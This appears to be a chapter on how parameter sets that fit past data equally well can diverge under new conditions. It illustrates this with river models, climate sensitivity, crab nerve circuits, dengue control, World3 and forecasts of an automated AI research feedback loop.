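*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) reviews other remedies, such as summary statistics that are less sensitive to the model's faults and extra parameters that absorb the mismatch. These methods can stop a known fault from distorting the estimates, but they can't add a mechanism the simulator lacks.

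*Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) tested a method on real radio measurements that its four-parameter simulator does not match well. The method first uses neural networks to summarise the data and estimate the posterior, then refines the result with a combination of ABC and MCMC. The refinement made the predicted signals match the observed ones much better. The paper suggests that a network trained to summarise data works better on unfamiliar observations than one trained to produce a posterior. This was a single application, judged on the data used for the fit, so the better match does not show that the estimated parameters were right.

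### Checking the ensemble

Simulation-based calibration tests a fitting method on problems with known answers. The modeller draws a parameter set from the prior, simulates data from it, runs the whole fitting procedure, and notes where the true value ranks among the values in the resulting ensemble. After several hundred repeats, every rank should be about equally common. If the true value ranks too often near the bottom or top, the ensembles are typically too narrow, and if it ranks too often in the middle, they are too wide. The test takes little computation with a trained neural network but a lot with MCMC, which has to start again for each simulated data set.

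A coverage test on the same simulations counts how often a range contains the true value. A correct 90% range should contain it in about 90 of 100 trials, and a result between 84 and 96 is compatible with chance. Ranges can pass this test without being useful, because a method that ignores the data and always returns the prior has perfect coverage on average. Modellers should therefore also check how much narrower the ranges are than the prior.

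Neither test can reveal a wrong simulator, because the simulator generates the test data. The exponential model with the missing ceiling would pass both. Detecting the fault requires real observations. One option is to measure coverage on data left out of the fit, as Vrugt's team did with the later years. The ranges must then include measurement error as well as parameter uncertainty.

A posterior predictive check uses the ensemble to simulate new data sets and tests whether the real one would look unusual among them. It works best on features that the fit did not target directly, such as the highest flow or a run of errors in the same direction. With one series of measurements, the exponential model passes, because its curve stays within about 5% of the true one and the measurement errors are 20%. Averaging 100 series reduces the error at each time to 2%. The averages then tend to lie above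 the fitted curve at times 2 to 4 and about 4% below it at time 6, which suggests that growth is slowing.

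## Do equally good fits still agree when conditions change?

A model can pass every check on the period it was fitted to and still predict poorly once conditions change. Parameter sets that fit the past equally well may give different predictions for a drier climate, a disease-control campaign or a laboratory where AI systems have taken over the research. Their predictions don't always diverge, though. When Brown's team blocked PI3K, their ensemble of loosely determined parameters still predicted the right response. Whether predictions diverge depends on whether the change makes a sloppy combination of parameters stiff.

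In the example with two decaying substances, raising one rate by 10% and lowering the other by 10% changed the total radiation at time 1 by only 0.003. If someone removes the second substance, the same shift changes the reading by 0.035, about ten times as much. The parameters and their uncertainties are the same, but the prediction now depends on the combination of rates that the data did not determine.

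### River models in a different climate

Hydrologists face this problem when they use past records to plan for climate change. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a series of tests, with harder tests for harder modelling tasks. In a split-sample test, the modeller calibrates on one part of the record and tests on another. In a differential split-sample test, the modeller chooses two parts that differ in climate, for example calibrating on wet years and testing on dry ones to plan for a drier future. In other tests, the modeller transfers the parameters to a neighbouring catchment. Klemeš called the power of these tests "rather modest" and regarded even complete success as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model.

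Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, ran such tests on 216 catchments in south-east Australia, where rainfall varies widely from decade to decade. They calibrated three models on every ten-year period in records that mostly ran from 1974 to 2006, then tested each calibration on every ten-year period that did not overlap with it. Most catchments had 156 such tests. To separate the effect of the transfer from the model's other faults, they compared the error of the transferred parameters with the error after recalibrating on the test decade. The table shows the typical increase in error.

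| Rainfall in the calibration decade | GR4J (4 parameters) | MORDOR6 (6 parameters) | SIMHYD (7 parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test decade | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| 15% higher than in the test decade | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Much of the loss therefore occurred even without a change in average rainfall, and a drier climate added to it. Moving from dry to wet decades caused a smaller loss. Models calibrated in wetter decades consistently predicted too much flow in drier ones, and vice versa. When average rainfall differed by 10 to 20% and potential evaporation by 1 to 2%, the predicted volume of water was typically wrong by about 20%.

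Catchments differed widely around these averages. On the Rose River, simulations of the decade 1978–1987 were similar whether the calibration decade had been wetter or drier. On Pranjip Creek, which had seen similar swings in climate, the simulations were spread widely, and their order from highest to lowest flow almost exactly matched the order of the calibration climates. Coron and colleagues could not explain which catchments would cause trouble, though the worst cases tended to be places where little of the rain reaches the river. Arithmetic may be part of the reason. If 15% of the rain becomes runoff and a model puts the share at 18%, its estimate of the water lost on the way is off by only three percentage points of rainfall, but it overestimates the river's flow by a fifth.

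Each of these calibrations kept only one parameter set, so a failure could mean that the model was unable to simulate both climates or that the calibration had picked the wrong set. In *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions*, Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2016) tried to distinguish these explanations. In their hypothetical example, one set scores 0.9 in ordinary years and 0.2 in a drought, while another, calibrated on the drought, scores 0.5 in ordinary years and 0.8 in the drought. Neither result rules out a third set that scores 0.8 in ordinary years and 0.75 in the drought. To find such sets, the researchers looked for those that were Pareto-optimal across the two periods.

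One study applied five models to 86 Australian catchments, which gave 430 cases. It used the differential split-sample test, calibrating each model on ordinary years and testing it on a drought. By the more lenient of two standards, the test failed in 282 cases, but in 155 of those the same model had a parameter set that performed acceptably in both periods. By the stricter standard, this was true of 120 of the 347 failures. Many of the apparent failures were therefore due to equifinality. Several parameter sets fitted the ordinary years almost equally well, and the calibration chose one that did badly in the drought.

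However, the search for robust sets used data from the drought. Someone calibrating before the drought began could not have told which of the candidate sets were the good ones. An ensemble would at least have included them and given a wider range of forecasts. The other failures may come from errors in the data or from equations that can't represent both climates. Fowler and colleagues cite Choi and Beven's study of a South Korean catchment, in which no parameter set was acceptable in all 15 categories of climatic conditions, although the model performed well on the record as a whole.

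More detailed physics has not reliably helped. In *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models*, Refsgaard and Knudsen (1996) applied Klemeš's scheme to three catchments in Zimbabwe, using a simple model, a detailed physical one and one in between. According to Fowler's team, the more complex models were no better at predicting flow after a change in climate.

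In other tests, calibrated parameters have performed well when conditions changed. *Crash tests for a standardized evaluation of hydrological models* (Andréassian and colleagues, 2009) tested GR4J on 600 French catchments. The model's median efficiency was 0.80 in the ordinary split-sample test and 0.79 when the two periods differed in climate. The drop may be small because climate differs less between decades in France than in Australia. By contrast, borrowing parameters from neighbouring catchments reduced the median to 0.55. Vaze and others, cited by Fowler's team, studied 61 catchments in south-east Australia and found that calibrated parameters generally remained acceptable if rainfall fell by no more than 15% or rose by no more than 20%.

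### More water or less?

Split-sample tests need a record of the new conditions, which nobody has for the late twenty-first century. Researchers can still check whether parameter sets that fit the past give similar projections for that period. Melsen, Addor and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping (dis)agreement in hydrologic projections*, did this for 605 river basins in the United States. They ran VIC, a widely used model, with 1,800 parameter sets in each basin and kept those that scored at least 0.5 against the flows of 1985–2008, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then ran the model with the accepted sets, using a climate model's simulated weather for 2070–2100.

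In 59% of the basins, all the accepted sets agreed on whether average runoff would rise or fall. In 11% they disagreed, even though every set was run with the same future weather. Most of the remaining basins had no acceptable set. Where the comparison was possible, equally acceptable parameters gave opposite answers in about one basin in six. Some of these disagreements may be small, since two forecasts close to zero can have opposite signs. The threshold was also lenient. Melsen and colleagues note that a stricter one might reduce the disagreement but would leave more basins without an acceptable set.

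The choice of climate model mattered more. When the researchers drove VIC with five climate models in turn, the direction of change depended on the climate model in 60% of the basins. *Effect of (quasi-)optimum model parameter sets and model characteristics* (Chamorro, Kraft and colleagues, 2017) compared these sources of uncertainty for two large rivers, using 1,000 well-performing parameter sets. Differences between parameter sets accounted for 3 to 8% of the spread in projections for the Ganges and 11 to 40% for the Rhine. Equifinality can therefore be a much more serious problem for one river than for another. *How do hydrologic modeling decisions affect the portrayal of climate change impacts?* (2016) reports that parameter sets with similar performance, but from different regions of parameter space, gave very different projections of catchment behavior.

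Melsen and Guse (2021), in *Climate change impacts model parameter sensitivity*, looked for the cause by measuring how strongly each parameter affects average flow under past and future weather. They used VIC and two other models in the same 605 basins. For each basin they took 100 parameter sets and changed one parameter at a time by 1%. Snow parameters became less important in all three models, as expected in a warmer climate. In 45 to 55% of the basins, depending on the model, at least one of the five most influential parameters dropped out of the top five.

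Hydrologists often calibrate only the few most influential parameters and fix the rest at standard values, but a parameter that seemed safe to fix may later help to control the forecast. The three models also disagreed about which parameters would gain influence, so a modeller can't reliably find the important ones by running a single model forward. The study used a high-emissions scenario, and slower warming would probably cause fewer changes. It also examined parameters individually, so it may have missed changes in the importance of combinations.

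An ensemble protects against only some of these failures. In *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes* (2012), Beven distinguishes three ways a model that fits current conditions may fail later. The inputs may move outside the range the calibration covered, the right parameter values may change, or different processes may become dominant. If only the inputs change, one of the accepted sets may still be right, as in the 155 cases that Fowler's team found. If the right parameter values change, perhaps because vegetation dies back in a long drought, a set that was right for the past can be wrong for the future. If a new process becomes dominant, no parameter set will help unless the model includes that process.

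### Why climate models agreed about past warming

Climate models provide the best-known example of compensating parameters. How much a model warms depends largely on forcing and climate sensitivity. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine particles released by burning fuel) and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists know the warming effect of greenhouse gases fairly well, but the cooling effect of aerosols is much harder to measure.

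*Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) compared twentieth-century simulations from a wide range of models. Total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two across the models, and those with higher sensitivity tended to have lower forcing. Most of the difference in forcing came from aerosols, whose assumed effect varied threefold. The models could therefore produce similar warming with quite different sensitivities.

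An invented example shows when this trade-off matters. Two models both assume a greenhouse forcing of 2.6 watts per square metre. Model A warms by 0.4°C per watt and has an aerosol forcing of −0.6. Model B warms by 0.8°C per watt and has an aerosol forcing of −1.6.

| Conditions | Warming in model A | Warming in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.8°C | 0.8°C |
| Greenhouse and aerosol forcing both double | 1.6°C | 1.6°C |
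| Greenhouse forcing doubles, aerosols unchanged | 1.8°C | 2.9°C |
| Greenhouse forcing doubles, aerosols disappear | 2.1°C | 4.2°C |

The models' predictions agree even under a much larger total forcing, as long as greenhouse gases and aerosols grow in proportion, but they disagree when the mixture changes. Reducing air pollution changes the mixture because aerosols fall out of the atmosphere within days or weeks, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries.

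In *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, Knutti (2008) argues that the correlation between sensitivity and forcing is neither surprising nor a problem if we treat the models as already conditioned on the observed warming. In that case, the good match with past warming can't also independently confirm the models. Knutti adds that the match may be partly spurious, because most models of the time left out the indirect effects of aerosols, such as their influence on clouds.

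Near-term warming was easier to constrain than long-run sensitivity, partly because the oceans absorb heat and delay the full response. In a simple model, the eventual warming is F/λ, where F is the forcing and λ is the extra heat the Earth radiates to space per degree of warming. While the oceans are still absorbing heat at a rate of κ per degree of warming, the warming is only F/(λ + κ). As an example, we can use F = 4, roughly the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, and κ = 0.8.

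| λ | Warming while the oceans absorb heat | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.7°C | 2.5°C |
| 0.8 | 2.5°C | 5°C |
| 0.4 | 3.3°C | 10°C |

Between the top and bottom rows, eventual warming quadruples while the warming along the way only doubles. Observations of current warming can therefore fail to rule out a long tail of high sensitivities. Knutti and Hegerl (2008) reported that the evidence constrained the transient rate of warming and the lower limit of sensitivity well, but that the upper limit was harder to establish.

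A forecast for a period of steadily rising forcing can succeed without separate values for λ and κ, because it needs only their sum. In *Transient climate response estimated from radiative forcing and observed temperature change*, Gregory and Forster (2008) used an equivalent relation, in which forcing equals a constant times warming, to project twenty-first-century warming under one standard emissions scenario. Their results agreed with the range from full climate models. The relation would fail if emissions stopped and the oceans approached equilibrium, because λ and κ would then have separate effects.

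Some conclusions do not depend on the trade-off between sensitivity and forcing. To detect human influence on the climate, researchers look for characteristic patterns of warming in space and time, and rescale each simulated pattern to match the observations. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) explains that errors in a model's sensitivity or in the strength of its forcing should not affect the result, provided the large-scale pattern is right.

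Later observations have revealed compensating errors in at least one newer climate model, CM4.0, from a United States government laboratory. Winton and colleagues (2020) argued from its simulated warming that the model responds too strongly to greenhouse gases, and that an excessive response to aerosols and land-use change had offset this error until recent decades.

Researchers have also narrowed the range of sensitivity with evidence from other conditions. In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Its 2021 report narrowed this to 2.5 to 4°C by combining the record of recent warming with studies of clouds and evidence from ancient climates. The evidence from ancient climates has its own uncertainties, but industrial aerosols played no part in those climates, so a modeller can't use them to offset a high sensitivity.

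### Nerve circuits at different temperatures

In crabs and lobsters, a small group of nerve cells drives rhythmic movements of the stomach. Three types of cell fire in a fixed order, about once a second. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different cell properties and connection strengths. Roughly 450,000 versions, about 2%, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals. The parameters of these versions varied widely, and some pairs with almost indistinguishable rhythms had very different connections.

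Heating is a good test of whether such circuits are equivalent. Warmth speeds up all the ion channels that carry current in nerve cells, but by different factors. Suppose a rhythm depends on the sum of two currents, whose strengths are 4 and 1 in one animal and 1 and 4 in another, so that both sums are 5. If warming triples the first current and doubles the second, the sums become 14 and 11.

Real circuits proved surprisingly robust to warming. In *Precise temperature compensation of phase in a rhythmic motor pattern* (2010), Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues warmed the crab's circuit from 7 to 23°C. The rhythm became about four times faster, but each cell still fired at the same point in the cycle. In 2012 they went beyond 23°C, and the circuits eventually lost their rhythm but recovered it on cooling. Timing varied more from animal to animal in this hotter range, especially among crabs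 that had been living in cold water, as differences that had been invisible at moderate temperatures began to affect the output.

Crabs live in water whose temperature changes, so evolution and the animals' own regulation have in effect selected circuits that work across a range of temperatures. A modeller who selects parameter sets at a single temperature can't assume they will work at others. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020), Leandro Alonso and Marder studied model circuits chosen because they kept the rhythm over a wide temperature range. Even in these circuits, gradually removing one type of current often had qualitatively different effects at different temperatures.

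### Forecasting the effect of disease control

Researchers often fit an epidemic model to an outbreak without control measures and then use it to predict what a control measure would do. Yu-Han Kao and Marisa Eisenberg studied this practice in *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* (2018), using the 2010 dengue epidemic in Taiwan as an example. Dengue passes from people to mosquitoes and back, so the model has a transmission rate for each direction. Perfect data would determine both rates, but with realistic data, even including counts of infected mosquitoes, Kao and Eisenberg could estimate only a combination of the two.

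That combination was enough to estimate the basic reproduction number, the average number of new infections caused by one case when nobody is immune, but not to predict reliably what an intervention would achieve. In an invented example, parameter set A has a rate of 0.4 from mosquitoes to people and 0.2 from people to mosquitoes. In set B, these values are swapped. The product is 0.08 in both sets, and we can choose the other parameters so that each infected person leads, through mosquitoes, to three more infected people.

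| Measure | New cases per case, set A | New cases per case, set B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Halve the rate from mosquitoes to people | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reduce that rate to 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Both sets give the same forecast for a measure that halves the rate, because halving the rate halves the product whatever the individual values are. Their forecasts differ for a measure that lowers the rate to a fixed level, with the outbreak dying out under set A and continuing to grow under set B. The same fit can therefore be adequate for comparing some policies and useless for comparing others.

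Kao and Eisenberg conclude that researchers could resolve the ambiguity by measuring several of the human and mosquito parameters directly, in the laboratory and in the field. More weekly case counts from the same uncontrolled outbreak would help less because they would mostly refine a combination of parameters that is already well determined.

### World3 and the limits to growth

World3 is a simulator of the world economy, population, food supply, pollution and natural resources. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues used it for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). In its standard run, population and industry grow until resources become scarce, and then both collapse during the twenty-first century. As in the logistic example, a forecast about the end of growth has to rely on data from a period of growth.

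The difficulty is especially clear in World3, where the share of industrial capital needed to extract non-renewable resources depends on how much of the initial stock is left. The share stays at 5% while more than about 60% of the stock remains, then rises steeply, reaching 50% when 30% is left. Two runs that differ only in their initial stock are therefore identical until the smaller stock falls below that 60% level. Before that, even perfect data on population and output could not show which stock was right, although the stock later helps to determine when growth ends.

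Critics soon tested how far the collapse depended on such choices. P. J. Vermeulen and D. C. J. de Jongh reported in *Parameter sensitivity of the 'Limits to Growth' world model* (1976) that small changes to a few parameters, made together in the 1970s, were enough to remove the population collapse. This is a serious objection to treating the standard run as a forecast, since nobody knew those parameters precisely. It does not show that growth can continue indefinitely. The Meadows team had already doubled the resource stock in one of their own runs, and rising pollution caused a collapse instead. They presented their results as likely patterns of behaviour rather than dated predictions.

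Gaya Herrington compared several World3 scenarios with observations in *Update to limits to growth* (2021). Of the two that matched most closely, one assumed larger resources and otherwise unchanged policies and ended in a clear collapse, while the other assumed rapid technological progress and ended in a much milder decline. Both had followed similar paths up to the present, so half a century of further data gave little reason to prefer either.

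Arjuna Nebel and colleagues went further in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023) and adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data. The new version still overshot and collapsed, though most of its peaks were higher than in the original standard run and came a few years later. It fits the data more closely, but the study is a point calibration, meaning it presents only one improved parameter set. To find out whether the data now favour a collapse, researchers would need to search for parameter sets that fit about as well but don't produce one, including sets with larger resource stocks or less harmful pollution.

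## Can past data show whether automated AI research would accelerate itself?

People did nearly all the research behind past AI progress, so a forecast for automated research has to extrapolate from human researchers to AI ones. The shift to AI researchers has already begun. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Better AI systems could do more research, which would produce still better systems. If this loop kept accelerating with computing hardware and human labour held fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

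Economists use an equation with two exponents to describe how AI research could speed itself up. A record of steady growth shows the ratio of the exponents, which determines whether automated research would accelerate, but not their size, which determines how soon it would do so.

### One ratio, many dates

The law is

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the level of AI software, meaning how much research work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, E is research effort, and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

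g = c · E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ describes how strongly extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays fixed, the growth rate halves each time the software level doubles.

Suppose effort grows at a steady rate g_E and software at a steady rate g. The growth rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β rise equally fast, so λ · g_E = β · g, and therefore

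g / g_E = λ / β = r.

The returns ratio, r, is the number of times software doubles for every doubling of effort. If r is 1.4, the exponents could be 1.4 and 1, 0.7 and 0.5, or 2.8 and 2. Under steady growth, every pair gives exactly the same curve, so more precise measurements of that growth can't separate them.

Now let AI systems take over all the research while the stock of chips stays the same. Effort becomes proportional to the software level, and the law turns into

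dA/dt = constant · A^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β = β(r − 1).

The growth rate is now proportional to A^ε. It rises as software improves if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1. Under this law, then, a steady record is enough to determine whether progress would accelerate.

With r above 1, the equation reaches infinity after a finite time,

T = 1/(εg),

where g is the growth rate at the moment of full automation. Nothing real becomes infinite, so T marks the latest date by which the law must stop working. People have taken such dates too literally before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population and dated its singularity to 13 November 2026. A month before that date, world population was still finite.

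That story comes from *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which also works through a timing example for AI. The example's numbers come from the full working paper behind GovAI's summary: λ is 1.40, β is 1.01, and software initially doubles every 4.5 months, a growth rate of 0.154 per month. These values make ε 0.39 and T about 17 months. Halving both exponents leaves their ratio, r, unchanged but halves ε, so T rises to about 33 months. The table adds a third pair of exponents with the same ratio, and sets the software level at automation to 1.

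| | λ = 2.80, β = 2.02 | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.70, β = 0.505 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio r | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Software level after 6 months | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| After 12 months | no longer defined | 26 | 9.9 |
| After 16 months | no longer defined | 4,100 | 29 |
| Blow-up time T | 8 months | 17 months | 33 months |

The second and third columns are close for the first few months, much like the two logistic curves with different ceilings. After 16 months they differ by a factor of more than 140, although their records before automation are identical.

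The table also gives all three columns the same starting growth rate, which probably understates the disagreement. Automation could suddenly increase effort by a large factor, and the growth rate would then be multiplied by that factor raised to the power λ. If effort rose tenfold, growth would become 25 times as fast with λ = 1.40 but only five times as fast with λ = 0.70. The two values of T would then differ by a factor of ten instead of two. All these times are measured from full automation, whose date is also uncertain.

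### Could a less steady record separate the exponents?

Past data can, in principle, show whether automated AI research would accelerate itself. When growth is not steady, the software growth rate g changes at a proportional rate of λ · g_E − β · g, where g_E is the growth rate of research input. If laboratories suddenly hire faster or slower, software growth moves towards a new steady rate, and it gets there sooner if the exponents λ and β are large.

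Suppose software has been improving threefold each year, and every laboratory then holds its research effort constant for a year. Software would improve 2.09-fold that year if β = 1.01 and 2.40-fold if β = 0.505. Measuring software progress to within a few per cent would therefore be enough to tell which pair of exponents was closer to the truth.

Real measurements are much coarser. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the computing power needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to an annual improvement of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold. With data of this quality, the exponents are therefore non-identifiable in practice, even if an unsteady record makes them identifiable in theory.

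Unsteady growth can also distort the estimate of r. Suppose r is really 1.39, and growth in research effort rises from 1.65-fold to 2.36-fold a year, which is close to recent staff growth at leading laboratories. Software growth takes time to catch up, so a researcher who divides its rate by that of research effort one year after the change gets 1.14 with the original exponents and 0.99 with the halved ones. The second result would wrongly suggest that automated research could not accelerate itself.

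Another difficulty, which Tadepalli raises, is that A has no natural units. One researcher might call software twice as good when it needs half the computing power for the same task. Another might square that measure and call the same software four times as good. On the squared scale, the growth rate doubles and β halves, even though the software is the same. Tadepalli therefore uses ratios of growth rates, in which the scale cancels out.

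The choice of scale doesn't explain the disagreement over dates, because T depends on β multiplied by g, and squaring the measure leaves that product the same. Halving both λ and β without changing the scale does have a real effect, because software growth then responds less to an extra researcher. But combining β from one study with g from another gives a wrong result if the studies use different scales. If the second study used the squared scale, the 17-month figure would come out at about 8 months.

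Even r remains uncertain. Tadepalli lists published estimates from Ege Erdil's team for chess and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the other two fields below.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Li and colleagues took a different range, 0.73 to 2.09, represented it with a simple probability curve, and kept β at 1.01. This gave a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median of T is about 17 months, but T has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten. The mean is infinite because T grows without limit as r gets closer to 1. Li's team chose the curve for illustration and did not fit it as a forecast. The calculation also leaves out the uncertainty about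 β, which would spread the dates further.

### What if research needs computers as well as researchers?

So far, research effort has been a single number, but AI research uses at least two inputs: thinking, and computing power for experiments. Automation would multiply the thinking while leaving the computing power fixed. How much total effort rises then depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows total research effort when computing power stays at 1 and both inputs have equal weight in the standard formula.

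| Amount of research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is below 1, effort cannot exceed a ceiling, however many AI researchers a laboratory runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the requirement is stricter, and with equal weights r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since a human research team of constant size would then produce an explosion without AI.

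Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies had spent their money. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more computing power per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of computing. If the two inputs replace each other easily, a small change in relative prices causes a large shift in that ratio. Whitfill and Wu built one dataset covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year).

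The first specification treats the second input as raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58. The second specification instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, calculated as research computing power divided by the computing power used for training. With the same dataset, it gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows. The first estimate therefore allows an explosion if r exceeds 1, while the second nearly rules one out.

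The two specifications use different prices. One uses the price of computing power, which fell sharply relative to wages during these years while companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper must be using it to replace other things, which implies a σ above 1. The other uses the price of an experiment at nearly the size of the largest models, which grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, presumably because they could not do without it, which implies a σ below 1.

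The quality of the fit can't show which specification is right. The second explains 98% of the variation in the data and the first 86%, but part of that gap is an artefact. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Training computing power therefore appears on both sides of the second equation, which automatically improves the fit. The assumption also makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

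The one-third figure is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. A wrong ratio would distort the estimates of σ only if the true ratio changed over time, because an error by the same factor every year would not affect them.

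Checks on parts of the data mostly reproduced the split. With DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, the two values were 2.30 and −0.01, so poor wage data probably did not cause the split. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, however, the first σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but their condition for an explosion changes at σ = 1, which lies between 2.58 and 0.89. The margin of error around 0.89 includes 1.

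The statistics reflect a practical disagreement about whether researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so experiments could keep getting faster on the same chips. But in Whitfill and Wu's second specification, better algorithms make each experiment more productive and improve the frontier models in the same proportion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. This constraint would ease if AI systems became better than people at predicting a large model's behaviour from tests on small ones, but records of human researchers can't show whether they will.

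### Two calibrations from 2026

Two papers published within six weeks of each other tried to calibrate the feedback loop with data on recent AI progress. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the papers address different questions.

Tadepalli's paper, from October, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly enough, because the tasks that still need people limit progress if only efficiency improves, and the same chips must cover more and more tasks if only capability does. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both must exceed 1.

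The efficiency return is the returns ratio r applied to the cost of running AI systems. In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 per year and research staff at 0.86, so the efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The capability return uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to increased computing power. METR also timed skilled people on 96 tasks, and the spread of those times suggests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Because the tasks depend on one another, reducing people's share of the work quickly raises the limit on total research, and the capability return is 3.45.

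To represent the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of input values.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions met | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, not the probability of one. The draws come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so wider or narrower ranges would change the share.

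The baseline for efficiency growth combines four estimates, and the answer depends heavily on which one you believe. The table shows each estimate divided by the same growth in research staff.

| Evidence on efficiency | Growth per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Falling price of answering hard science questions equally well | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
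| Computing power needed for image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Only those improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The first three give a return above 1, and the last gives one far below 1. Only the first measures the cost of running a trained model, which the theory requires, and it covers a small set of models from April 2024 to November 2025. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022. Dividing the two growth rates assumes steady growth throughout. Without steady growth, the result can be far off, as the hiring example above showed.

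Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September, looked for the strength of the loop as it operates now. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many AI benchmarks on one scale. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so this is 1.
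2. The response of capabilities to better algorithms. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises the ECI by about 0.065 points, which makes this 6.5.
3. The response of research effort to better capabilities, measured as the proportional increase in effort for each extra ECI point.

The loop sustains itself if the third quantity exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

There is almost no direct evidence on that third quantity, so Cunningham and his co-authors made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too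 high, and it covers only engineering, which is one part of research. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham's team lists one study in which algorithms improve tenfold each year when every stage of development is counted. At that rate, if effort triples each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough.

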